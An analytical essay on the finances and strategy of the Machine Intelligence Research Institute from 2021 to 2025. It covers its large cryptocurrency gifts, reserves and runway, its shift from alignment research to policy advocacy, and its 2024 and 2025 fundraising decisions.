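Neither Buterin nor the anonymous investor seems to have made another large gift. MIRI's list of major donors shows nothing from the investor after 2021. It lists $5.4 million from Buterin, nearly all of it from his May 2021 gift and the "over $1M" he had given before.

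Large gifts have an advantage over steady support from many people. Once MIRI had the money, no donor could withdraw it, so MIRI could drop a failing programme and look for a new direction without first persuading several hundred people. But without a yearly appeal, MIRI also had fewer occasions to hear complaints like those of 2019 about its secrecy, and less financial reason to respond to them.

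MIRI has only partly acknowledged losing touch with small donors. In 2026 it wrote that it had been "highly uncertain" how much support to expect from its December 2025 campaign, because it had not held one since 2019 and both its strategy and the world had changed. It did not blame the 2021 gifts. About 155 donors to the 2025 campaign had given before. Leaving aside anonymous donors, whom MIRI counts as one, this means at most about 155 of the 348 donors to the 2018 campaign came back.

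Some of the others would have stopped giving over seven years anyway, and no figures show how many MIRI would have kept with a yearly appeal. The cryptocurrency gifts also did not cause all of the loss, since MIRI had already dropped its yearly campaign in November 2020, before it received either gift.

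## Living on reserves from 2021 to 2023

MIRI ended 2021 with $29.6 million, more than four times what it had spent that year. Over the next two years it raised $2.8 million and spent $12.2 million, and it still had $19.7 million at the end of 2023. It held no campaign in any of the three years. The figures below come from the tax returns that ProPublica publishes.

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
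|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 25.77 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Total income | 25.56 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Spending | 6.81 | 5.33 | 6.88 |
| Income minus spending | +18.75 | −3.42 | −5.02 |
| Net assets on 31 December | 29.61 | 23.76 | 19.66 |

The cryptocurrency gifts make it hard to see MIRI's ordinary income in 2021. US charities have to report how much of their support comes from the general public, and they can leave "unusual grants" out of that calculation. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists contributions of $5,307,865 for 2021 without those grants. The excluded $20,463,456 equals Vitalik Buterin's gift plus $16,085,297, which confirms that the MKR lost about 3% of its value before MIRI finished selling it.

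Excluding the two gifts, contributions fell from $7.6 million in 2020 to $5.3 million in 2021, $1.6 million in 2022 and $1.2 million in 2023. These contributions would have covered 78% of MIRI's spending in 2021 but only 17% in 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant had provided $7.7 million over two years, or about $3.85 million a year, and MIRI found no replacement of that size.

Even the $1.2 million overstates what donors gave for MIRI's own work, because MIRI also held money for AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI might develop. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) shows that $921,000 of the year's grants were restricted. Apart from the time-restricted MKR money, the AI Impacts fund was the only restricted fund whose balance changed that year, so most or all of the $921,000 was probably for AI Impacts. That leaves about $280,000 for MIRI itself, enough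 to cover roughly two weeks of its spending.

### Runway with and without the locked money

For each year, the next table uses MIRI's spending in the following year ($5.33 million, $6.88 million and $6.51 million) as its expected budget. The last column subtracts the part of the MKR gift that was still locked under the donor's schedule on 31 December.

| End of | All net assets | Without the locked MKR money |
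|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.61 ÷ 5.33 = 5.6 years | (29.61 − 13.09) ÷ 5.33 = 3.1 years |
| 2022 | 23.76 ÷ 6.88 = 3.5 years | (23.76 − 10.59) ÷ 6.88 = 1.9 years |
| 2023 | 19.66 ÷ 6.51 = 3.0 years | (19.66 − 8.09) ÷ 6.51 = 1.8 years |

The figure of 5.6 years is a little high because MIRI spent less in 2022 than it had planned. At the planned rate of about $6 million a year, its reserves would last 4.9 years.

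The last column is too pessimistic because it leaves out the locked money, which MIRI would eventually get. At the end of 2022, MIRI had $13.17 million outside the lock and was about to spend $6.88 million a year. The MKR gift would supply $2.5 million in each of 2023 and 2024, so MIRI would need $4.38 million a year from its other money and would have $4.4 million of that left at the start of 2025. The final $5.59 million of the gift would then become available, and the two sums together would last another 1.45 years. The total is 3.45 years, the same as if the lock had never existed. The lock makes no difference to the total for the other two years either.

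### Why the money lasted

MIRI later said it had gone so long without needing to raise money because of the major support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" while it reconsidered its strategy.

The support mattered much more. MIRI spent $19.0 million over the three years, slightly less than the two cryptocurrency gifts brought in. If it had kept spending at the 2020 rate of $7.7 million a year, it would have spent another $4.1 million and ended 2023 with about $15.5 million, still enough for two years at that rate.

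MIRI's spending fell by $2.4 million between 2020 and 2022, but salaries account for only $0.6 million of that. The largest identifiable saving was rent. MIRI spent $1,074,570 on premises in 2021 and $269,072 in 2022, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes charities' tax data. This drop makes up 55% of the fall in total spending from 2021 to 2022. MIRI also got back about $134,000 in security deposits in 2022, so it had probably given up some of its space. It then had free use of an office in Berkeley, a benefit it valued at $32,530 for 2022 and $224,584 for 2023.

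MIRI employed 31 people at some point in 2021 and 32 in 2022, but the makeup of its staff changed. The highest-paid employee in 2021, the programmer Edward Kmett, earned $599,902 and isn't among the best-paid staff listed for 2022. MIRI's total pay fell by about $437,000 between the two years, less than Kmett's 2021 salary.

All this fits MIRI's account of winding down an engineering-heavy programme, since a charity with fewer senior engineers needs less money and perhaps less space. But "scaled-back research" makes it sound as if MIRI became much smaller, when the main change was that it spent less.

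In 2023 spending rose by 29%, back above its 2021 level. Payments to contractors rose by about $690,000 and grants to other organisations by $308,000. Salaries rose by $618,000, including a $385,000 increase in Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay, from $188,233 to $573,477. About $993,000 of the year's spending was not really MIRI's own, because it came from money restricted to particular purposes, probably almost all of it for AI Impacts. Leaving AI Impacts out of both reserves and spending would lengthen MIRI's runway at the end of 2022 from 3.5 years to about 4.

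### Cash, stocks and bonds

In December 2024 MIRI wrote that most of its reserves were in "a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds". This was not yet true when the reserves were largest.

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on 31 December | 17.24 | 13.72 | 8.27 | 2.19 |
| Stocks and bonds on 31 December | 12.05 | 9.88 | 11.38 | 12.58 |
| Investment result for the year | about +1.6 | −2.1 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

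At the end of both 2021 and 2022, MIRI held almost 60% of this money in cash. It then paid its bills from the cash and mostly left the investments alone. From 2022 to 2024, it bought less than $1 million more in securities than it sold. Stocks and bonds became the majority of its reserves mainly because MIRI was spending the cash.

The 2021 result is an estimate. MIRI reported $271,965 in interest and dividends, and its net assets rose by $1.3 million more than its income minus its spending. The extra $1.3 million is most likely an unrealised gain on its investments.

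In 2022 MIRI's securities lost $2.43 million, a fifth of their value at the start of the year. MIRI didn't have to sell them, and they recovered about half the loss in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, investments added roughly $1 million, or 5% of what MIRI spent, so they did little to make the money last. The good markets that MIRI mentioned in its 2024 update were those of 2024, when it earned enough from investments to cover more than a fifth of its spending.

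Holding so much cash turned out well. If MIRI had put all $17.2 million into the same mix of securities at the end of 2021, it would have lost about another $3.5 million in 2022, and the 12% gain of 2023 would have recovered only part of that. This was partly luck, since in another year the securities could have risen. But a charity that expects to spend $5 million to $7 million a year has good reason to keep the next two years' expenses out of the stock market. It can take more risk with money that a donor has locked until 2025. MIRI's securities in 2021 and 2022 were worth slightly less than the locked part of the MKR gift, but it is unknown whether MIRI planned this.

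### The search for a new plan

After the 2017 research programme failed, MIRI's research leaders started looking for a replacement. MIRI's tax return for 2021 describes continued work on its main research agenda while it wound down the 2017 programme. The returns for 2022 and 2023 add that the leaders were seeking promising new directions.

The Agent Foundations work produced the clearest result, Scott Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets", which MIRI announced in May 2021 in the same newsletter as the two cryptocurrency gifts. "Finite Factored Sets" is about how to infer which of two things came first only from how they vary together. Researchers usually approach such questions with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, a method associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Garrabrant instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and breaks it into independent factors.

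Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and two factors, the first toss and the second, determine which one occurs. Whether the first coin lands heads depends only on the first toss, while whether the two coins match depends on both. In Garrabrant's framework, a variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are among those that determine the other, so the result of the first toss comes before whether the coins match. The theory provides a way to recover this kind of ordering without drawing the diagram first.

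MIRI began a more practical effort, the Visible Thoughts Project, in late 2021. It offered bounties for long records of a fantasy role-playing game in which the person running the game wrote down every thought behind each piece of the story. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on these records would write out its own "thoughts" and so become easier to understand. It expanded the project in 2022, and the project was still going in 2023.

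In 2022 MIRI also set up a team to work on machine learning, following a research agenda that Nate Soares sponsored. Vivek Hebbar led the team in 2023, according to a summary of that year's tax return by Cause IQ, a directory of nonprofit finances. MIRI's leaders did not present this programme as the replacement they were looking for.

Much of the rest of MIRI's output was argument. In 2021 Yudkowsky published a series of conversations with other people in the field. In one, he debated Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, on how suddenly AI would overtake human abilities, with Yudkowsky expecting the more abrupt change. By then he thought the situation "incredibly grim", and his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" explained why at length. Another post that year announced, half as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity".

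These writings cost little to produce. MIRI put its total outreach spending for 2022 at $193,521, less than 4% of its budget. Outreach spending rose to $948,460 in 2023, as MIRI moved towards public communication. The 2023 total included $200,000 for the Center for AI Policy, a separate advocacy group.

MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other organisations working on AI risk, including Redwood Research, a newer alignment nonprofit. It often sent job applicants to Redwood if they didn't fit MIRI's narrower research. By the end of 2021 MIRI had dropped the idea of leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, which it had been considering a year earlier.

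### Whether MIRI held too much

At the end of 2021, a reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors every year estimated that MIRI had about 5.2 years of runway. The reviewer was generally unsympathetic to charities that wanted much more than 18 months, because money held in reserve could fund work now, at that charity or another, and future donors could fund future work. The reviewer also thought large reserves made it easier for an organisation to go off course, because it no longer had to convince anyone that its work was worth funding.

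MIRI's own target is higher. It aims for at least two years of reserves so that it can hire people and start long projects with some confidence, and choose when to spend time raising money. But 5.2 years is far above that target too.

The amount in dispute was smaller than $29.6 million, however, because MIRI could not have spent the locked money in 2022. Two years of spending at the 2022 rate would cost $10.7 million, and $5 million of that would come from the MKR schedule. MIRI needed to keep $5.7 million of the $16.5 million that was not locked, so about $10.8 million was surplus by its own standard. A year later, after the market losses and with a higher budget, the same calculation gives a surplus of $4.4 million.

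MIRI had roughly $11 million in early 2022 and could have spent it on its own work, but its leaders had just given up on their main programme. Hiring more researchers would have meant either expanding work they no longer believed in or paying people to look for a plan. The second option made some sense, and MIRI did some of it. But tripling the budget probably would not have made the search much faster, because MIRI was short of ideas that Soares and Yudkowsky thought might work.

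MIRI could also have given the money away, which looks like a stronger option given how urgent it thought the problem was. In a poll in late 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. If that is right, five years of reserves cover more than half of the remaining time, and a dollar left unspent until the end of those five years may come too late to matter.

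But many other groups were not short of money in 2021. By the reviewer's rough calculation, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 6.2 years of runway, even more than MIRI. The Centre for the Governance of AI had two to three years and wasn't actively seeking donations. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had 1.7 years, but it spent only about $400,000 a year, so it could not have absorbed much of $11 million without becoming a very different organisation. The reviewer concluded that many of the groups doing the best research already had strong finances or disclosed too little to judge. He gave that year's donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because it supported individual researchers.

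There were surely some good uses for the money, such as funding individual researchers, but MIRI gave away only $10,000 in 2022 and $318,000 in 2023. It might reply that its donors had chosen MIRI and could have funded those researchers directly. That is a reasonable answer for money MIRI expects to use, but a less convincing one for a surplus it has no plan to spend.

The events of 2023 are the best evidence for keeping the money. Public interest in the dangers of AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT, and MIRI decided to change its strategy. It raised its spending by $1.55 million in a year when contributions fell by a quarter. It could start building a communications team without first asking donors to fund work in which it had little experience. If it had given away its surplus in early 2022, it would still have had about two years of money, but much less room to expand while it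 was losing $2 million in the markets and its ordinary income was disappearing.

This defence relies on hindsight, since MIRI hadn't kept the money for a publicity campaign. But a reserve is meant to cover expenses that an organisation can't predict. MIRI might also have been able to raise the money in 2023, when its subject was in the news, but it didn't ask.

The criticism that MIRI let its money sit idle seems to me overstated for 2021 and weak by the end of 2022, but the reviewer's worry about accountability is harder to answer.

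### Out of touch with donors

MIRI still kept much of its research private, which the reviewer wrote made it "very difficult for me to evaluate them". The failure of the 2017 programme had not changed the reviewer's opinion much, because the reviewer had never given MIRI much credit for research that outsiders could not see. This assessment would have been more of a problem for MIRI if it had needed donations.

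MIRI then told its supporters less. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022 and did not return until April 2024. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined the communications team, wrote that issue and summarised almost two years of news. MIRI also published no general strategy update between December 2020 and the start of 2024. Its staff kept writing and speaking in public, and by 2023 Yudkowsky was reaching far more people than the newsletter ever had. But essays on why AI is likely to kill everyone didn't show donors how MIRI had spent the last year's money or what it would do with more.

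Gifts that the auditors classed as contributions rather than grants fell from $662,330 in 2022 to $278,992 in 2023, the first full year without a newsletter. Possible reasons include the lack of a newsletter, the collapse in cryptocurrency prices in 2022, and supporters' knowledge that MIRI had plenty of money. Some supporters had presumably taken MIRI's advice to give elsewhere.

MIRI recorded fundraising costs of $134,589 in 2022 and $158,442 in 2023, although it ran no campaign in either year. For 2024 it reported only $22,430. Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes make up nearly all of the 2023 figure, so it is mostly an estimate of how staff divided their time. They may have spent that time on foundations and existing donors. Their fundraising did not bring in much money for MIRI's own work.

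## The new strategy and the 2024 fundraiser that was not held

MIRI announced a new plan on 5 January 2024, three years after it had told supporters that its main research programme had largely failed. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI intended to present this plan to donors in its first formal fundraiser since 2019, but in December it decided that it had enough money to wait another year.

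### From alignment research to an international halt

MIRI's policy goal was for the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It wanted the halt to last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. It did not want a permanent ban, and wrote that never building such systems would be an enormous tragedy. If governments were not ready to stop, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

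Until recently MIRI had thought such an agreement so hard to reach and enforce that it put more hope in a technical solution. It changed its mind partly because alignment research, including its own, had made so little progress. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which seemed to leave less time for research that was already too slow.

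The other reason was that the public and officials took the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. In March, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

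This is good evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would act. Taking notes on extinction risk is a much smaller step for senators than agreeing to a treaty that stops a major industry. Bourgon himself thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

The case for the new strategy depends heavily on the claim that alignment research can't succeed in time. In the comments on the announcement, a MIRI staff member agreed that without this premise they would be much less keen on government intervention. Another commenter disputed the premise. They estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and argued that because many of them shared the same background assumptions, their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists spent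 decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and the commenter thought alignment might look just as stuck until someone tried different concepts.

The objection is a good argument against moving the whole field into advocacy, but a weaker one against MIRI's own decision, because its leaders had spent three years looking for a new approach to alignment without finding one they believed in.

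### The dissent in the footnotes

A footnote in Bourgon's announcement included a disagreement from a colleague identified only as "Lisa". This was Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanks by her full name in another footnote and whom Stewart identifies as the manager of MIRI's research programme.

Thiergart agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had a greater advantage over other organisations in research. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether an AI system meets them. She saw a greater shortage of strong technical arguments for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies than of philosophical arguments for the public. She also thought influencing the companies and building an academic consensus was more promising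 than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

MIRI adopted part of her proposal. By April it was launching a technical governance team, initially Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team's 2024 papers covered how countries could verify an agreement on AI development and what safety tests of AI systems can and cannot establish.

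MIRI also continued to spend more on research than on outreach, according to its audited accounts for 2024.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 5.10 | 3.25 |
| Outreach | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Management and general | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| Fundraising | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Total | 7.08 | 6.48 |

Research spending fell by 36% and outreach spending rose by 85%, but research still received almost two-thirds of the two programmes' combined spending. These figures understate the change, because MIRI now counted technical governance as research. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) describes the year's research programme entirely in terms of AI governance, although MIRI still employed alignment researchers such as Scott Garrabrant.

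### What a charity may spend on lobbying

MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but MIRI may not support political candidates and may spend only a limited amount on lobbying. Bourgon wrote that this status somewhat restricted MIRI's policy programmes, and that it worked closely with organisations that had more freedom to advocate.

For a charity of MIRI's size that has chosen to be judged on its spending, the yearly limit is $225,000 plus 5% of its spending above $1.5 million. MIRI calculated its 2024 limit as follows:

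$225,000 + 5% × ($6,508,698 − $1,500,000) = $475,435

MIRI spent $56,933 on lobbying that year, 12% of the legal limit. It appears to have spent $232,701 the year before, much of which may have been its $200,000 grant to the Center for AI Policy. Its lobbying spending therefore seems to have fallen by about three-quarters in the year after it made policy a top priority.

MIRI could work on policy without lobbying. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation, so a charity can brief officials on a danger or publish research on treaties without using up its lobbying allowance. The spending limit did not constrain MIRI in 2024, yet when Roko, a user of the EA Forum, asked that year what MIRI was doing, a staff member cited its charity status as a limit on its work in Washington. MIRI may have been cautious, or it may not have had enough staff to do more.

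### A plan that needed more staff

Gretta Duleba, who managed the communications team, followed with details of its work on 29 May in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024). The objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Her main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected officials respond to voters.

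Duleba rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and to ask only for measures that already seemed politically realistic. She wrote that other organisations were already taking that approach, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate a measure as drastic as a shutdown. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

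MIRI planned to start with material that would stay useful for years, including a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. It would use interviews and social media to draw people to this material. It decided against organising protests or building demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities, since other groups were doing both. It also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already limiting what MIRI could do.

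Duleba thought the main obstacle was a shortage of staff. MIRI wanted people who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared its outlook, and few candidates met all three conditions. Still, MIRI now had a plan and needed more people to carry it out, so it had a clearer use for new money than at any time since 2020.

MIRI's plans for a fundraiser became firmer at the same time. In April, Stewart wrote that MIRI would "potentially" hold one at the end of the year. In May, Duleba wrote that MIRI would fundraise later that year, for the first time in five years.

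### Why MIRI called it off

On 2 December 2024, MIRI published a short update instead of holding a fundraiser. It expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, which was more than it had usually held going into past fundraisers. It had expected to have less than two years of reserves by then, and attributed the difference to spending less than planned and to strong stock and bond markets.

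MIRI probably expected its spending to keep rising as it hired, since $16 million would last 2.3 years at a flat $7 million a year. If it spent $7 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, the middle estimate it later published for that year, the money would last 2.1 years.

MIRI's investments earned $1.42 million after fees in 2024. Without that money, the same calculation gives 1.95 years, so the good markets were enough to lift MIRI above its two-year threshold. But MIRI had presumably expected some return, so only the excess was a surprise.

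MIRI never published its original budget for 2024, so its savings on costs are harder to measure. Slow hiring probably explains some of the savings, since MIRI named hiring as the main uncertainty in its forecast for 2025. If so, MIRI's reserves looked healthy partly because it had not yet hired the teams it was saving for.

MIRI also saved less than it expected. In the update, it projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024, but it later reported $6.5 million on its Form 990. MIRI does not explain the difference of about $909,000 in any of its published accounts.

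MIRI made the projection with a month of the year left. To overshoot by that much through ordinary spending, MIRI would have had to spend about three times its usual monthly amount in December. The projection was more likely out of date or incomplete.

Spending from the AI Impacts fund, which MIRI held for that research group, may explain the largest part of the difference. The fund fell from $416,870 to $166,395 over the year despite about $310,000 in new restricted money, so MIRI must have spent about $561,000 from it. If the $5.6 million covered only MIRI's own work, this spending would account for about 60% of the difference. However, MIRI's figures for earlier years in the same update roughly match the totals ProPublica publishes, which cover all spending, and this counts against the explanation.

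Pay might account for some of the rest. MIRI's tax return lists about $355,000 in retirement contributions, deferred pay or untaxed benefits for Garrabrant and another researcher, Abram Demski. Garrabrant's share was $222,834, up from $26,856 the year before. A projection based on ordinary salaries could have left out this money. Together with the AI Impacts spending, it comes to about $916,000, very close to the difference, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

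Whatever its cause, the error also reduced the reserves. If MIRI had spent $5.6 million and received the same income, it would have ended the year with $16.1 million in net assets, almost exactly what it projected. Instead it ended with $15.2 million, which is 2.03 years of runway on the rising budget used above. MIRI still met its target, but by about 11 days instead of six weeks.

### Gifts as a signal

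MIRI said it had no urgent need for money but still invited donations. It did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also support its communications and policy work. Donations over the next few months, or even messages from potential donors, would help it judge how far it could expand.

MIRI saw reason for hope because the new case was simpler and less technical than the old one, and many more people had now heard that AI might cause human extinction. But it worried that if donors did not respond, it would have to change its plans drastically and scale back its ambitions.

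The worry was reasonable. Donors who gave to MIRI because few other groups studied the mathematics of alignment might see little reason to pay for interviews and policy papers, and might agree with Thiergart that research was MIRI's real strength. Even donors who wanted an international halt could doubt that an organisation of researchers was the right one to campaign for it.

But asking for gifts in this way was a poor test of demand. If few people gave, they might have disliked the new strategy, or they might have believed MIRI when it said it did not urgently need money. A formal fundraiser with a target and a closing date would have been much more informative, and MIRI would have had the result a year earlier, before it hired more people.

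The response in December appears to have been small. Excluding restricted grants, MIRI received about $286,000 in contributions and grants in all of 2024, enough to fund a little over two weeks of its work. A much better response came only with the 2025 campaign, in which 62% of the money donated came from people who had given before.

### Complaints about a thin update

On the EA Forum, a reader found it unusual that MIRI's end-of-year post contained "barely any details" of what it had done, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team replied, agreeing that the update was light on details. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, setting up teams, moving to a larger office and working on projects it had not yet announced. The staff member called the question about donors "totally fair" and thought it reasonable for them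 to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

This answer was honest, but it undermined the purpose of the invitation. MIRI wanted to treat early gifts as a sign of future support, but its staff were telling donors they had good reason not to give yet.

Another reader, on the discussion site LessWrong, followed the links in the update, found two technical governance papers and four media pieces involving Yudkowsky, and asked whether this was everything. MIRI staff replied that the list was incomplete, but the year's public output had been "quite small".

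*MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, written by Mitchell Howe, gave a fuller account several months later. Howe wrote that the team had grown from two people to five in the first months of 2024, and he was one of the new writers. The team missed its 2024 launch dates for the new website because of trouble with web developers, changes of strategy and, above all, difficulty with the writing itself. It made many false starts as it tried to explain technical and upsetting ideas to ordinary readers without losing precision.

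MIRI's staff also disagreed about what would persuade people. Senior staff knew the many ways clever, technically minded readers misunderstood their arguments, and the new writers had experience teaching difficult subjects to less technical people. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything. MIRI discussed them at a retreat in August and began testing messages on outsiders.

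Howe described 2024 as a year for building capacity and said some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. This explains the thin update better than secrecy does, although MIRI was also keeping quiet about at least one large project.

The complaint was still fair. MIRI had spent $6.5 million and could have listed its hires, its papers and its delayed website, and explained the delays, as Howe later did. A longer update in December would have taken very little effort and given donors something to judge when MIRI asked for their support. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2025 appeal repeated the request for a list of outputs, this time with budgets.

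### What justifies a two-year target

In the December update, MIRI said it "generally" aims for two years of reserves. It did not explain this figure or mention that in 2019 it had wanted only 1.25 to 1.5 years. Under the 2019 target, MIRI would have needed $8.75 million to $10.5 million in reserves for a $7 million budget, and it had at least $4.7 million more than that.

A year later, MIRI explained that a large reserve let it hire with confidence and choose when to raise money. These reasons justify a substantial reserve, but they don't explain why the target rose, because in 2019 MIRI was also hiring quickly for long projects and was satisfied with a smaller reserve.

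A better justification is that MIRI's income had almost disappeared. In 2019 contributions covered 75% of its spending, according to ProPublica's figures, but in 2024 they covered only 9%. The usual runway formula ignores this difference. If each year's contributions had continued at the same level, the reserves would have lasted as follows:

- End of 2019: $8.62 million ÷ ($6.8 million − $4.55 million) = 3.8 years
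- End of 2024: $15.24 million ÷ ($7.0 million − $0.60 million) = 2.4 years

By this measure MIRI was in a weaker position in 2024, even though it had far more money. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because MIRI had not been asking for donations. But it also had no recent evidence that donors would give if asked, and it was about to hire people whose jobs depended on those donations. A larger reserve would give it time to find other funders, or to shrink gradually if an appeal failed.

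The higher target also ties up money that MIRI could otherwise spend on work it considers urgent. At $7 million a year, the extra half to three-quarters of a year comes to $3.5 million to $5.3 million. This probably mattered little in 2024, when MIRI had trouble finding the right people and could not have hired much faster with a larger budget. It would matter more once MIRI had more good candidates than it could afford.

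The two-year target makes sense for an organisation with so little income, but it was a poor reason for cancelling the fundraiser. MIRI expected to spend up to $7 million in 2025 and had received about $0.6 million in contributions in 2024. It had slightly more than two years of spending in reserve in December 2024, so it would be far below the target a year later unless it raised several million dollars. To end 2025 with two years of spending at $8 million a year, it would have needed about $7.8 million in new money.

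Waiting until the end of 2025 gave MIRI time to prepare a book and a new website to show donors, and gave its new teams time to produce more work. A weak appeal in 2024 might also have put off people who would give more generously later. But MIRI could have held a smaller campaign in 2024 to find out who still supported it. Waiting left it with a much larger sum to raise the following year and less time to adjust if donors said no.

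## The December 2025 fundraiser

On 1 December 2025 MIRI opened its first formal fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million by the end of the month. It raised $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million of this, and SFF supplied the other $1.6 million as a matching grant.

### How MIRI set its targets

MIRI based its fundraising target on its budget. Its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, and it wanted its usual two years of spending in reserve. It expected to hold $10 million on 31 December if it raised nothing more.

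2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

SFF had offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations, which left $4.4 million for donors to give.

MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million. It did not publish the calculation, but the same formula gives that figure if MIRI spends $10 million a year, roughly the top of its forecast.

2 × $10 million − $10 million = $10 million

The matching grant stayed the same size, so donors would have had to give $8.4 million.

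MIRI based these targets on what it wanted to spend. Its most successful earlier campaign, in 2017, had raised $2.5 million including matching money. MIRI was now asking donors for $4.4 million, not counting matching money, and it acknowledged that this would take "a major increase in donor support".

Part of the $6 million target was for growth. The $8 million budget included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff. Without them, MIRI would spend $7 million to $7.4 million, about the same as in 2025, and the formula would give a target of $4 million to $4.8 million. A donor who wanted MIRI to stay its current size could therefore treat the last $1.2 million to $2 million as optional.

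| Planned for 2026, $ million | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The figures don't add up exactly because MIRI rounded them. "Research" here mostly means technical governance. In 2024 MIRI spent almost twice as much on research as on outreach, but for 2026 it planned to spend more on outreach. This brought its budget in line with the priority on communication and policy that it had announced two years earlier.

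The spending forecast is the weakest number in the calculation. MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025, but its later accounts imply that it spent about $7.7 million. A year earlier, it had underestimated its 2024 spending by $0.9 million. If the 2026 forecast is too low by similar percentages, $16 million would last between 1.7 and 1.9 years.

### What MIRI asked donors to fund

The appeal centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They think people can still prevent this by not building one.

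The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Some journalists called the book a must-read, while others dismissed it.

The book's authors had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime", and MIRI wrote that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in. MIRI gave no figure for either, so donors could not judge whether the book had been worth the money.

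The evidence for the book's influence was also thin. MIRI reported that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year before, and that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. Most of this evidence comes from MIRI's own conversations, and AI would have been in the news in 2025 without the book. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the effect with confidence.

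The communications team had about seven full-time staff, including both authors. MIRI wanted to hire someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses to it, someone to maintain relationships with allies and journalists, and someone to measure which arguments and formats work. The last job makes sense, but it suggests that MIRI was planning to expand the team before it had a good way to judge the team's work. MIRI did not yet know whether it could afford one or two new people or many more.

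MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. It also wanted to respond faster to events. Its writers and analysts have since launched AI StopWatch, which MIRI describes as a channel for AI news and analysis.

The technical governance team had worked mainly on broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and what an international halt would look like. In 2025 it published a research agenda, helped write a draft treaty to accompany the book, and then developed it into a fuller draft agreement. The team now wanted to write proposals that a sympathetic politician could use straight away. One of its questions was which laws would be needed to require tamper-proof checks on how companies use their AI chips.

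This team already had some access to officials. It had taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Four days before the campaign opened, chief executive Malo Bourgon had an invitation to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. But Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers handled most of MIRI's contact with policymakers, and MIRI wanted more people who could do that work.

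Donors who cared mainly about alignment research got one sentence. MIRI still supported a small amount of it.

### How the match worked

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in its 2025 grant round. A charity could ask to receive some or all of its grant only as outside donors gave, and it chose the matching rate, the deadline and the amount of outside money it hoped to raise. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a charity might accept this condition because its application would then count for more.

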